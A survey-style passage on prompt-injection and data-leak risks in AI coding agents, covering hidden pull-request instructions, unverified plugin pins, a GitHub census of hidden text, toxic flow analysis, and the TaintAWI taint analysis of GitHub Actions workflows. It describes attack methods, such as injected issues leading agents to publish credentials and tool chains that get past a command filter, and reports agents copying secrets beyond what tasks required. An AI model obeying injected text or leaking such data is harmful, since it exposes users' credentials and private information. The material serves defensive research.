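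eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* describes a flaw, disclosed in July 2026, in Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. Someone with access to one project could hide instructions in the description of a pull request. The website did not display them, but the API returned them to any agent that a colleague asked to review the change. The agent then worked with the colleague's permissions, which might cover projects the attacker could not open. Microsoft acknowledged the report.

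The Azure DevOps attacker needs an account with access to a project, so fewer people could carry out this attack than one through a public issue or a Sentry key. A company's private projects still belong in the inventory, because the possible damage depends on the permissions of the person running the agent. A senior engineer who reviews a contractor's change may have access to far more than the contractor does.

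### Plugins and skills

A plugin can add skills, commands, scripts and MCP server connections to an agent all at once. Red Hat (2026) warns that the user agrees only to the installation. After that, a skcan invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts a server, all with the user's full permissions. In the setup Red Hat describes, updates are not verified, so reinstalling a plugin installs whatever its repository contains at that moment.

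*When Your Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* (Abutbul, 2026) examines skills that help Claude Code manage a project's software packages. In the attack it describes, a malicious skill installed through a plugin controls where a package comes from. The skill remains available in every later session until someone finds and removes the plugin, as Red Sky Alliance notes in its account of the research.

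One common safeguard is to pin a plugin's version. Git, which stores most plugins' code, identifies each version by a long string called a hash. A marketplace records the hash of the version that someone reviewed, and the agent should install only that version. In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. With automatic updates on, this required no action from the user.

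*Plugin4Shell*, by the German technology blogger Sakis (2026), reports that by 21 September Claude Code had a fix from version 2.1.179 and Codex from version 0.146.0. Copilot had none, and Gemini CLI, a discontinued product, was not going to receive one. AIR Security argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem because the agent itself interprets the pin. The company sells its own marketplace, which it says was unaffected, but its argument is consistent with the flaw it describes. A reviewer who finds a pinned version in a configuration file therefore also has to check whether the installed agent verifies it.

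AIR Security reported that 925 skills already in use could be hijacked through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. Its later description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem is hard to reconcile with that finding. Plugin4Shell differs because it defeated the usual protection against such hijacking. A substituted plugin can also run code directly, so it would be dangerous even if the model ignored every hostile instruction in its context.

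### How much hidden text on GitHub is hostile?

Most of the hidden text for AI agents that Nakibly and Babo found in their census, published in November 2026, was harmless, although hidden text looks suspicious and the attack on Azure DevOps depended on it. Researchers had already shown that injections can succeed against agents on GitHub, for instance with GitInject, a framework that reproduces attacks in live workflows.

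The 143 million items searched included every public issue and pull request that users created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest, including comments and reviews, came from an archive that records only part of GitHub's activity. The search also covered the README files of the two million most-starred repositories.

They looked for concealment rather than suspicious wording. In issues, pull requests and comments, this meant extracting HTML comments, which remain in the raw text but don't appear on the page. They had first tried matching 3,721 suspicious phrases against a month of GitHub text. After they removed the output of review tools and anything written by repository owners, 123 candidates remained. Of these, 116 were false alarms, many of them ordinary English that happened to match or people discussing prompt injection.

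After the researchers filtered out routine markers from bots, 4.9 million items still contained hidden text. A fast model flagged 34,448 of them for possible instructions to an AI agent, and a stronger model kept 13,141. Sixty percent of those contained only text that GitHub had copied from a project's own templates, the forms that contributors fill in. Nakibly and Babo reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed that 2,281 contained text meant for AI agents.

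| Use of the hidden text | Items | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects directing their own agents | 1,519 | 178 | An agent marks an issue as taken so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | 156 | A team has its AI reviewer write in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing other people's agents | 345 | 96 | A template reserves one section for the human contributor |
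| Attacking other people's agents | 43 | 32 | An outsider tries to obtain the agent's access token |

In two thirds of the items, projects were directing their own agents, and project insiders wrote 94 percent of these. The practice grew about fivefold between June and September, from 1.9 to 10.1 items per million new issues and pull requests. The top five projects posted 56 percent of these items. Almost as many projects posted items to steer an AI's writing.

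The balance was similar in READMEs. Of the 107 repositories with confirmed text for AI agents, 80 had text that steered what an agent wrote and four had attacks. Invisible Unicode characters, which attack demonstrations often use, appeared in 1,777 READMEs, almost always for ordinary reasons such as emoji or Persian spelling.

A reviewer who treats hidden text as a sign of attack will nearly always be wrong. Only about one in 114,000 of the items with hidden text was a confirmed attack. Even among the 2,281 items certainly intended for AI agents, only one in 53 was. The models may have missed some attacks, but hidden text would be a good indicator only if they had missed a great many.

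Asking a model to pick out the attacks produced many false alarms and missed some attacks. Of the 1,019 items that the stronger model had labelled "attack" and that remained after the template check, only 32 were attacks. The model had labelled the other 11 confirmed attacks as attempts to steer an AI's writing. It saw only the title, the hidden text and a little information about the author and repository, so a classifier given the whole item might do better. On these results, an alert is a reason for a person to look at the item, but the absence of an alert is weak evidence that the item is safe.

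Removing all HTML comments before the agent reads an item stops this kind of attack. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks with the comments removed, the only model that had previously obeyed any of them obeyed none. But this filter would also delete projects' messages to their own agents. Nakibly and Babo instead recommend that the harness filter by author, removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping hidden text written by the project's members and bots. Filtering by author does not stop injections in visible text.

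Untrusted content can enter through comments that imitate a project's own status markers. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in ten projects, that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker, and an agent or script that doesn't check who wrote it gives a stranger's comment a maintainer's authority. Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a project's real marker, and they did not examine whether the code that reads the markers checks the author. A reviewer with access to that code can find out for a particular project.

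## Which tools, data and outbound channels can that content reach?

After finding the entry points, reviewers list what the agent could do once untrusted text is in its context. For each tool, they record what it does, which identity and credentials it runs under, whether a person must approve its use, which data it can read and where its output goes.

The entries can differ between installations of the same product. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* compares three ways of running the company's agents.

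| | Automated job on a build server | Agent in the developer's editor | Chat on the GitLab website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A service account combined with the user who started the job | The user | The user |
| Approval by a person | None | For terminal commands and changes on GitLab | For changes on GitLab |
| Private data within reach | What the user can open within one top-level group of projects | Everything the user can open on GitLab, plus the local working directory | Everything the user can open on GitLab |
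| Ways out | Changes on GitLab within that group; the sandbox blocks other external communication | Changes on GitLab, and unrestricted network access | Changes on GitLab |

The agent in the editor can reach the most, and GitLab relies mainly on the user's approval to keep it safe. Nobody approves the automated job's actions, so its safety depends on the sandbox, the limits on its scope and the tools its author gave it.

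Software can compile part of this list, but a reviewer needs to know what the software covers. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes an automated audit tool run on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. When the tool analysed source code, it detected risky capabilities in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it could not yet parse JavaScript properly. When it ran the servers instead, it detected risky capabilities in all nine.

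### Comments and pull requests as outbound channels

GitLab says the restrictions on its automated jobs break the lethal trifecta, partly because the sandbox blocks external communication. One of its own example attacks shows a way around that block. A hidden instruction in a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) leads a code-review agent to read an access token from the build environment and post it in its review comment. The project is public, so the attacker can read the comment.

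An agent can also leak data through a pull request, an issue or a commit. A reviewer who lists only network connections would miss these, because the agent is using the code-hosting service as its owner intended. The risk depends on who can read the destination. A comment may be harmless on a private project, but anyone can read it if the project is public.

Private data can also leave through other workplace services. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) got private data out of a test system through an email, a Slack message, a page in the note-taking service Notion and an issue in the project tracker Linear.

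### Toxic flow analysis

A list of tools does not show how an attacker might combine them. Invariant Labs (2025) introduced a method for this, toxic flow analysis, in July, shortly after the security company Snyk had acquired the firm. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that an attacker could use to do harm, even if each tool is harmless by itself. The analysis has three parts:

1. Build a graph of the sequences in which the agent could call its tools.
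2. Label each tool by how far its output can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it can send data out.
3. Search the graph for dangerous sequences and score them.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines the labels that its MCP-scan scanner gives to tools. An *untrusted content* tool returns text that an attacker may have written. A *private data* tool reads information such as the user's files. A *public sink* can pass information to the attacker, for example by writing to a public repository. A *destructive* tool can do irreversible damage, for example by deleting a file or sending money. One tool can have several labels.

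The scanner looks for two kinds of flow. A data-leak flow combines untrusted content, private data and a public sink, which together make up the lethal trifecta. A destructive flow requires only untrusted content and a destructive tool. Checking for destructive flows covers some harm that the trifecta leaves out, but perhaps not a backdoor in a public repository, since a maintainer can reverse a commit and the tool that made it may therefore not count as destructive. A reviewer worried about corrupted code may have to add a label for it.

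Invariant Labs did not explain in its announcement how it calculates the scores. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) ranks sinks by how severe the type of operation is, whether user-controlled input can reach the sink, and how sensitive the data available there is.

According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), toxic flow analysis can draw on an agent's configuration and on records of its actions in production. Both depend on a complete list of tools, as an attack on the coding editor Cursor showed in August 2025. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) explains that an outsider could create a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking service, sometimes by emailing a company's support address. When a developer pointed Cursor's agent at the ticket, the agent searched local files for credentials and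 sent them out in a web address.

MCP-scan would have missed this flow because it examined only the MCP servers that users had installed, and the attack used tools built into Cursor. Snyk then added an option to include the built-in tools.

Running the scanner, which Snyk now calls Agent Scan, also carries a risk. Snyk warns that the scanner has to start local MCP servers to read their tool descriptions, so it runs whatever commands the configuration file contains. Snyk advises users to scan unfamiliar configurations inside a sandbox.

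### The GitHub MCP case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates a complete data-leak flow. In it, a user owned both public and private repositories and had connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to GitHub's MCP server. The attacker only needed to be able to file an issue in one of the public repositories. The attack began when the user asked the agent to look at that repository's open issues.

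| Step | What the agent did | Label | What could have blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the public issues, including the attacker's | Untrusted content | A filter that hides text from outsiders |
| 2 | Read the user's private repositories | Private data | Credentials for the public repository only, or a rule that allows one repository per session |
| 3 | Opened a pull request in the public repository and included the private data | Public sink | A person who read the proposed change before approving it |

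The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plans to move abroad and their salary. The agent used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no flaw for GitHub to patch. Each tool worked as intended, but they all used the same credentials, so a request about a public repository could lead the agent to read private ones.

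Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs reports that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A reviewer should record the approval setting people actually use as well as the default.

The labels in the table can also be hard to assign. In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, Ntousakis (2026) points out that the server uses one tool to read files from both public and private repositories, so whether a call reads private data depends on which repository the agent names. A graph with one fixed label per tool has to treat every file this tool reads as private, so it will also report flows that involve only public data. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool return each repository's confidentiality along with the file or having the server offer separate tools for public and private repositories.

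GitHub has since added protections at both ends of this path. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its hosted MCP server would scan tool calls to public repositories for secrets. This can stop an agent from publishing an access token, although users can usually override the block. The scan probably wouldn't have stopped this leak, because a salary or a travel plan doesn't look like a credential.

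Lockdown mode, which GitHub (2025) introduced in December, would have stopped the attack at the first step. In public repositories, it shows the agent only text from users with push access, meaning those who can change the code. But the agent then can't help with outsiders' bug reports, which may be why a project wanted an agent.

### Why combinations matter

In ordinary software, a programmer decides which function calls which. An agent's model chooses its tools while it works. Invariant Labs argues that a reviewer therefore has to consider every possible combination of tools. Twenty tools have more than a million combinations, even ignoring the order of the calls.

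Labelling tools by what they can access considerably reduces the number of combinations to review. Suppose an agent has five tools that return untrusted content, four that read private data and three public sinks, with no overlap. There are 60 ways to choose one of each, and each is a possible data leak. Many will be near-duplicates, and restricting the three sinks would address all 60. A reviewer still has to decide which combinations are realistic.

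*AgentRaft* (2026) looks for agents that expose more data than a task needs. To rule out unlikely tool combinations, it first compares the inputs and outputs of each pair of tools and drops the pairs that could never pass data to each other. A language model then checks the remaining pairs.

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on MCP servers. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, a language model judged whether the first could supply data to the second or create a condition the second needed. In a sample of 100 servers, the model rejected 79 percent of these connections. Fixed rules then kept only chains of two to four tools that began with untrusted input and ended in a potentially harmful operation.

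The system reported 20 chains in the sample, and the researchers reproduced the predicted harm for 19 of them in a sandbox. When they ran the last tool in each of those 19 chains without the earlier steps, it never produced the same harm. In one confirmed chain, a tool for running commands refused dangerous commands but checked only the text of each command. An attacker could use another tool on the same server to write a forbidden operation to a file, then have the first tool run that file.

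Without its checks on the evidence for each report, the system reported 96 chains, of which 27 were real. The checks removed 68 unconfirmed reports, but also eight confirmed ones. For a sensitive agent, a reviewer might reasonably accept the longer, unfiltered list.

Zha and colleagues called the tools directly, so their results show what the tools can do but not whether a model would follow an injected instruction to use them that way. They also considered only chains within a single server. Developers often connect several servers to one agent, and Zhao and colleagues built nine of their ten test chains from tools on different servers. They ran each chain ten times in Cursor, without human approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded.

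The chain that never worked was meant to leak work plans by putting them in folder names on a website for record collectors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to combine tools with unrelated purposes. They also tried one chain with seven models. It failed every time with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but usually leaked the data with DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A chain can also run through more than one agent. For code review, GitLab recommends a looser version of Brauchler's two-model split, in which one agent reads the merge request and passes written notes to a second agent, which posts the comment. But the first agent can also read the project's files, so if an injection causes it to copy something confidential into its notes, the second agent may publish it.

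### How accurate is toxic flow analysis?

Invariant Labs gave no detection rates in its announcement, and later studies don't settle how well the scanner finds toxic flows. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that MCP-scan detected only four servers in a set of generated malicious ones, and all four had poisoned tool descriptions. That is a poor result, but the test covered only hostile servers. Toxic flows can also arise among honest servers, as in the GitHub case, and the scanner might do better or worse at finding those. Zha and colleagues left Snyk's scanner out of their comparison because it examines installed configurations, whereas they were analysing source code.

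The consultancy Thoughtworks has followed the method in its regular survey of new technology. In November 2025, its *Toxic flow analysis for AI* described the method as "still in its early stages". By April 2026, Thoughtworks was strongly encouraging teams that work with agents to use it, but gave no figures on its accuracy.

The best available evidence is about how accurately a language model can label tools. Zhao and colleagues sorted 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers into three categories that closely match untrusted content, private data and public sink. A language model assigned the categories from the tools' descriptions, and three people checked its work. They judged 85.5 percent of the model's labels correct, and the model found 98 percent of the labels they considered right. An automated labeller like this will therefore miss little that is in the descriptions, but it will add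 some false labels.

Descriptions can also be a poor guide to what a tool does. The analysis flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky, but Zhao and colleagues could confirm a risky capability in only 1,062 when they ran them. Some of the others may have been harmless, and some may not have worked in the test, since about 30 percent of the servers needed accounts with outside services that were hard to obtain. The true number of risky tools is probably between the two figures.

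Of the 1,062 confirmed tools, 1,043 had just one of the three capabilities, and only two had all three. Reviewing tools one at a time would therefore find very few complete leaks. Zhao and colleagues counted six tools that could both bring in outside text and send data out. That count may be too low, because a tool for fetching web pages can also leak data, as in the attack on Cursor.

### MCPHunt: tracing data with planted secrets

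A graph shows where data could go, but not how often an agent sends it there. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens using canaries, fake secrets whose later appearance shows where data went. The tests had no attacker, only legitimate user requests and honest servers.

The researchers connected agents to eight MCP servers, including ones for files, databases, web browsing and shell commands. They placed canaries that looked like real credentials in configuration files, database tables and other likely places. Each agent carried out routine tasks, such as exporting an administration page or writing a deployment script. The researchers recorded every tool call and checked whether a canary the agent had read in one place later appeared in something it wrote elsewhere. Five models worked on 147 tasks under several conditions, producing 3,615 recorded runs, or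 traces.

Some tasks required the agent to copy secrets, for example when the user asked it to copy everything in a folder. GPT-5.4 copied them in 81 percent of these cases. Li and colleagues focused more on tasks where the agent could have left the secrets out, such as writing a summary or a report. They call copying secrets in these tasks "policy-violating", although the tasks did not necessarily include an explicit policy. The rate of such copying ranged from 11.5 percent for GPT-5.2 to 41.3 percent for MiniMax-M2.7.

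How often models copied canaries depended heavily on the route the data took. Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.4 copied them in 74.4 percent of runs that moved data from a web browser to local storage, but in only 2.6 percent of runs that turned files into documentation. It never did so when it merely came across secrets while working on something else. All five models had high rates on the browser route. One plausible reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that a browser returns a whole page as text, whereas an agent can leave a column out of a database query.

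The researchers compared the two influences by predicting policy-violating copying from the type of route alone and from the model alone. By their measure of how much each improved the prediction, the route accounted for 62.2 percent and the model for 32.0 percent. They caution that these figures describe their data and do not estimate causes. The split also depends on the routes and models they chose, and a more varied set of models might have narrowed the gap.

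These results help a reviewer decide which connections on a paper map to examine first, since two routes that look alike on the map may carry secrets at very different rates. They also show that the map's labels can become outdated while the agent works. Once an agent has copied a password into a report, any tool that reads the report is a private data tool, and any tool that publishes it can leak the password. Blocking untrusted content would not prevent this leak, because no injection is involved.

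The rates do not measure theft, because many of the canaries ended up in another file or database on the same system, where an attacker would still need a way to reach them. The researchers also wrote all the tasks themselves and have not checked the rates against agents in real companies.

Li and colleagues then tried to reduce the copying. Detailed instructions about what to leave out lowered GPT-5.4's policy-violating rate from 13.9 to 0.3 percent, but worked less well on two other models. A brief reminder about privacy had little effect on any of the three. In a small trial with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the browser route, they added a guard that blocked writes containing known canary strings. The share of runs in which a secret still got through fell from 79.5 to 51.3 percent.

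### What exact matching misses

Canaries make leaks easy to detect because a program only has to search for a known string. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a benchmark that searches nine output channels for canaries. Each canary has a random ending, so a match identifies the task it came from. The benchmark also weights canaries by the damage a real leak would do, and database passwords and cloud keys have among the highest weights.

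The canary has to be convincing, however. The benchmark's canaries begin with the word "CANARY", which a capable model could easily recognise as a sign of a test. MCPHunt's canaries imitate the formats of real keys, so they are less likely to reveal the test.

MCPHunt's detector uses exact matching to find a whole canary or a distinctive part of at least ten characters. It misses secrets that the agent has encoded, paraphrased or summarised, so its rates understate how much sensitive information moved. Li and colleagues had a language model examine 150 traces in which the detector had found nothing, and it flagged 8 percent as disclosing something sensitive. None contained a complete canary. The researchers do not treat the 8 percent as the detector's error rate, because the model used a broader definition of disclosure.

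This limitation matters most for information that can be worded in many ways. If the agent in the GitHub case had described the user's salary as "a little above average", searching for the original figure would not have found the leak.

Canaries also track only the private data, but a reviewer may need to know whether the attacker's text influenced an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces a benchmark for that question, with 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from an untrusted source reaches or influences a sink. In some cases, the agent rewords the content, stores it and uses it in a later session, or lets it determine an action without repeating any of it. For example, an issue could lead an agent to open a pull request that contains none of the issue's words.

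## How does taint analysis find injection paths in automated workflows?

A single configuration file describes much of an agentic workflow's data flow. It specifies the event that starts the job, the text that goes into the model's prompt, and the commands that run afterwards. A program can therefore trace text from an outsider through the file without running a model. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, describe such a program, TaintAWI, and apply it to 13,392 workflows. AWI stands for agentic workflow injection, their term for flaws that let text from an issue, pull request or comment influence a workflow through a model.

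### How data moves through GitHub Actions

Maintainers write a GitHub Actions workflow as a text file in the repository. An event, such as a new issue, starts the workflow. It contains one or more jobs, each a sequence of steps. A step either runs shell commands or calls an *action*, a reusable component that often comes from another organisation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish an action that runs their coding agent.

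GitHub gives the workflow a record of the event, including the issue's title and body. Maintainers can put a placeholder for any of these fields into a prompt, a script or an environment variable, and GitHub replaces it with the field's text. A step can save its result as an output for later steps, and one job can pass outputs to another. GitHub also gives the run an access token for the repository, and maintainers can restrict the token's permissions.

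Workflow placeholders were a security problem before workflows included AI models. If a workflow pastes an issue's title into a shell script, part of the title can run as code. Developers usually prevent this by putting the title in an environment variable, which the script reads as data. This doesn't protect a model from prompt injection, because the model receives the same words either way.

### PromptPwnd and Clinejection

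In Google's repository for its coding agent, Gemini CLI, the workflow for sorting new issues took the precaution of keeping each issue's title and body in environment variables, but then included both in the prompt. Anyone could file an issue, and the agent had tools to edit issues and access to several credentials, including a GitHub token that could write to issues and pull requests. Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 disclosure by the company Aikido Security, describes a test in a private copy of the repository with test credentials. An injected issue led the agent to publish those credentials in the issue's text. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

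A similar workflow at Cline, an open-source coding tool, may have led to an attack on real users. The security researcher adnanthekhan explains in *Clinejection* that from 21 December 2025, anyone with a GitHub account could start Cline's triage agent by opening an issue. The issue's title went into the prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline had restricted the agent's GitHub token, but the triage workflow shared a cache with the workflow that published nightly releases, so code that ran during triage could reach the publishing credentials.

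The researcher tried for more than a month to get a response from Cline, then published the flaw. Cline took down the workflow on 9 February 2026. It also replaced its credentials but deleted the wrong token. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that installed another program, OpenClaw. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline said OpenClaw was not malicious. The researcher could not confirm that the intruder got in through the triage workflow, but considered it the most obvious route.

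Microsoft (2026) reported in June that it had observed injection attempts in other public repositories whose workflows used AI tools from several vendors.

### TaintAWI's sources, sinks and guards

TaintAWI begins with a specification, T = ⟨Src, Snk, San⟩, which lists the sources, sinks and sanitisers. In taint analysis, a sanitiser is anything that makes a tainted value safe. TaintAWI's sanitisers are guards that stop an outsider from starting the agent.

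| Set | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Text that people write on GitHub | Titles and bodies of issues and pull requests, comments, reviews |
| Sources | Details of a contributor's change | Branch names, commit messages |
| Sources | The whole event record | A single value that contains several of the fields above |
| Sinks | Prompts of agents with tools | The prompt inputs of the Codex, Claude Code and Gemini actions |
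| Sinks | Operations in later scripts | Editing an issue, pushing code, calling GitHub's programming interface |
| Guards | Settings of the action | A list of users who may start the agent |
| Guards | Conditions in the workflow | A check that the event came from a project member |

TaintAWI recognises prompts using a catalogue of how each action works. Wang and colleagues built the catalogue by using a language model to analyse the documentation and code of 1,033 actions. It classed 160 as agentic, meaning that they give a model tools, and 572 as plain calls to a model. The rest used no model. Of the 1,033 actions, 453 accepted a prompt, 371 passed a model's output to later steps, and only 21 could restrict who started them. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 entries and agreed with 95.9 percent of the fields. They also reviewed the most widely used actions by hand. If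 the catalogue omits an action's prompt input, TaintAWI cannot detect an injection path through that input.

TaintAWI also examines how a workflow configures its guards, because an access list gives no protection if it admits everyone. NVD's *CVE-2026-44246 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a less obvious example in the medical-imaging project nnU-Net. The only entry on its workflow's access list was the account that had opened the issue, so an attacker could get on the list by opening one. The project fixed this after a report from Wang and colleagues.

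TaintAWI doesn't count an instruction in the prompt to ignore injection attempts as a guard. Wang and colleagues point out that the instruction is part of the same natural-language context as the attack, and nothing outside the model enforces it. It may still reduce how often injections work, but TaintAWI cannot measure that effect, so it reports the path regardless of the prompt's wording or the model used.

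### The dependency graph and the five rules

For each workflow W, TaintAWI builds a graph G_W = (V, E_cf, E_df, α). The nodes V are values and operations, such as an issue's title, a prompt, a variable or a shell command. The control-flow edges E_cf show which operation can run after which. The data-flow edges E_df show where a value can go. The last element, α, stores details about each node, such as its job and its position in the file.

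Some edges in the graph come directly from the workflow file, as when a placeholder puts an issue's title into a prompt. Others link a step's output to a later step, or one job's output to another job. TaintAWI also does a limited analysis of the shell scripts and JavaScript inside the workflow to detect, for example, when a script copies one variable into another. It uses the catalogue to mark which nodes are prompts and which are model outputs.

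Five rules then operate on the graph. Each node u has a taint state τ(u), which is ⊤ if the node is tainted and ⊥ otherwise. We write u ⇝ v when data can flow from u to v, directly or through other nodes. Prompt(A) and Output(A) are the prompt inputs and model-written outputs of one call to an action A, and Snk_P2S is the set of sinks in later scripts.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
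| 1 | u ∈ Src → τ(u) = ⊤ | Text that an outsider can write is tainted |
| 2 | τ(u) = ⊤, u ⇝ v → τ(v) = ⊤ | Anything that receives tainted data becomes tainted |
| 3 | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), A ∈ Agentic → P2A | If tainted data reaches the prompt of an action with tools, there is a prompt-to-agent path |
| 4 | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), v ∈ Output(A) → τ(v) = ⊤ | If tainted data reaches any model's prompt, every output of that call becomes tainted |
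| 5 | τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w, w ∈ Snk_P2S → P2S | If a tainted output reaches a sensitive operation in a later script, there is a prompt-to-script path |

In a prompt-to-agent path, the attacker influences what the agent does with its own tools. PromptPwnd and Clinejection both began this way. In a prompt-to-script path, the model may have no tools. It writes an answer, and an ordinary script later acts on that answer with the workflow's permissions, so removing the agent's tools could leave this path open even though it would close a prompt-to-agent path.

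After applying the rules, TaintAWI checks whether an outsider could start the run. It discards any path that a guard blocks and reports the rest.

### Why every output counts as tainted

Ordinary taint analysis requires information about which of a component's inputs can affect which outputs. Argus, the first taint analysis for GitHub Actions workflows, determines this from each action's code. *Argus* (Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an action that replaces the quotation marks in an issue's text and returns the result. Argus can detect from the action's code that the output still contains the attacker's text, and then track that output into a shell command.

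A language model has no code that shows which words in a prompt affect which words in the answer. Tracking copied text would also miss cases where an attacker's text influences the answer without any of its words appearing there. Rule 4 therefore treats all the model's outputs as tainted once any tainted text enters its prompt.

The rule is designed to over-report. Many of these outputs will be harmless, either because the injection fails or because a later script accepts only a few safe values. Wang and colleagues advise developers to check a model's answer against a strict list before using it. But the guards in their specification all concern who can start the run, so a workflow that follows this advice might still be reported.

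### From an issue to a label

OpenAI's repository for its coding agent, openai/codex, had both kinds of path in a workflow that labels new issues. Codex chooses the labels in the first job, and the second job applies them.

| Step | What becomes tainted | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens an issue | The title and body | 1 |
| The workflow inserts both into the prompt for Codex | The prompt; TaintAWI reports a prompt-to-agent path | 2 and 3 |
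| Codex writes its final message, a list of labels | The message | 4 |
| The first job passes the message to the second job | The job's output | 2 |
| A script in the second job reads the message and extracts each label | The script's variables | 2 |
| The script adds each label to the issue | The labelling command; TaintAWI reports a prompt-to-script path | 5 |

OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* explains that by default only users with write access to a repository can run the action. This workflow overrides that default to let anyone run it, presumably because it has to sort issues when members of the public file them.

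The example also shows that an injection path may allow little harm. In Wang and colleagues' simplified version, GitHub supplies the issue number and the model supplies only the labels, so an attacker using the prompt-to-script path could only mislabel their own issue. The damage possible through the prompt-to-agent path depends on what Codex can do within its sandbox.

Small differences in the second job can make the same design much more dangerous. In an example workflow that Google published for its Gemini action, the model returned issue numbers as well as labels. The script checked the labels but not whether the numbers belonged to the issues it had sent to the model, so a stranger's issue could change the labels on someone else's. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows that had adopted this example or a close variant. Google corrected the example after they reported the problem.

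GitHub's template for summarising new issues had a more serious flaw. The model had no tools and only wrote a summary, but the workflow pasted that summary into a shell command before the shell interpreted the command, so part of the summary could run as code. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but projects that had already copied it kept the old version. These copies account for 93 of TaintAWI's reports.

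### What TaintAWI found

The 13,392 workflows came from 10,792 repositories, and each called at least one action in the catalogue. TaintAWI analysed them all in about 12 minutes and reported 519 as vulnerable. Wang and colleagues reviewed every report by hand and judged 496 exploitable under their threat model, a precision of 95.6 percent. Others had already reported 153 of these publicly, but the projects had not fixed them. The remaining 343 were previously unknown.

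The researchers prioritised disclosing 187 of the new cases, in repositories that had GitHub stars or a record of successful runs. They formally reported 85 of these. For the other 102, they found no private way to report the problem, so they asked the maintainers to provide one. By publication, they had received 26 responses. Maintainers had fixed 21 cases and accepted three more. OpenAI and Google had acknowledged the other two, in the Codex labelling workflow and Google's Gemini example.

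These responses are good evidence that the paths exist in real projects and that some maintainers think they are worth fixing. But "exploitable" in this study is a judgement based on reading the workflow. Wang and colleagues do not describe attacking each of the 496, and they acknowledge that some paths may be hard to use in practice, for example because a secret is unavailable or the workflow fails when it runs. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) instead tests injections in live workflows.

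The total also combines very different risks. Of the 496 cases, 419 had a prompt-to-script path and 103 had a prompt-to-agent path; 26 had both. GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, accounts for 393 of the cases. TaintAWI classes it as a plain model call, so under rule 3 none of those 393 can have a prompt-to-agent path. They must therefore be the same 393 cases (419 minus 26) that had only a prompt-to-script path.

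The figure of 103 workflows is therefore more relevant to a reviewer of coding agents. The other 393 matter to anyone who lets a script act on a model's answer, but restricting an agent's tools would not protect them. The division between the two groups also depends on the catalogue. Daelman points out that an optional setting connects ai-inference to GitHub's MCP server, which gives the model tools. TaintAWI's classification could miss a prompt-to-agent path in a workflow that uses this setting.

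### Comparison with four other tools

Wang and colleagues ran four existing tools on the same workflows. Two of them match patterns. Prompt Injection Scanner looks for steps that appear to use AI and checks whether untrusted fields enter them. Aikido's rules for the OpenGrep scanner mainly look for untrusted fields placed directly in a prompt and for certain risky Claude Code settings.

The other two, Argus and CodeQL, follow data through the workflow. GitHub, which develops CodeQL, added taint tracking for Actions workflows after finding that its earlier query caught only simple injections. The new version follows data across steps, jobs and separate workflow files, and partly analyses shell scripts. Neither tool had rules for models, so Wang and colleagues gave both the list of agent prompts that TaintAWI uses, but not the rules for following a model's output.

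| Tool | Workflows reported | Confirmed cases found | Confirmed cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 418 |
| OpenGrep with Aikido's rules | 1,658 | 73 | 423 |
| Argus | 831 | 66 | 430 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 420 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 | 0 |

TaintAWI's zero in the last column results from the design of the comparison. The researchers had no complete list of the vulnerable workflows, so they measured every tool against the 496 TaintAWI findings that they had confirmed. TaintAWI therefore could not miss any of them, and a real flaw that only another tool found would not have counted.

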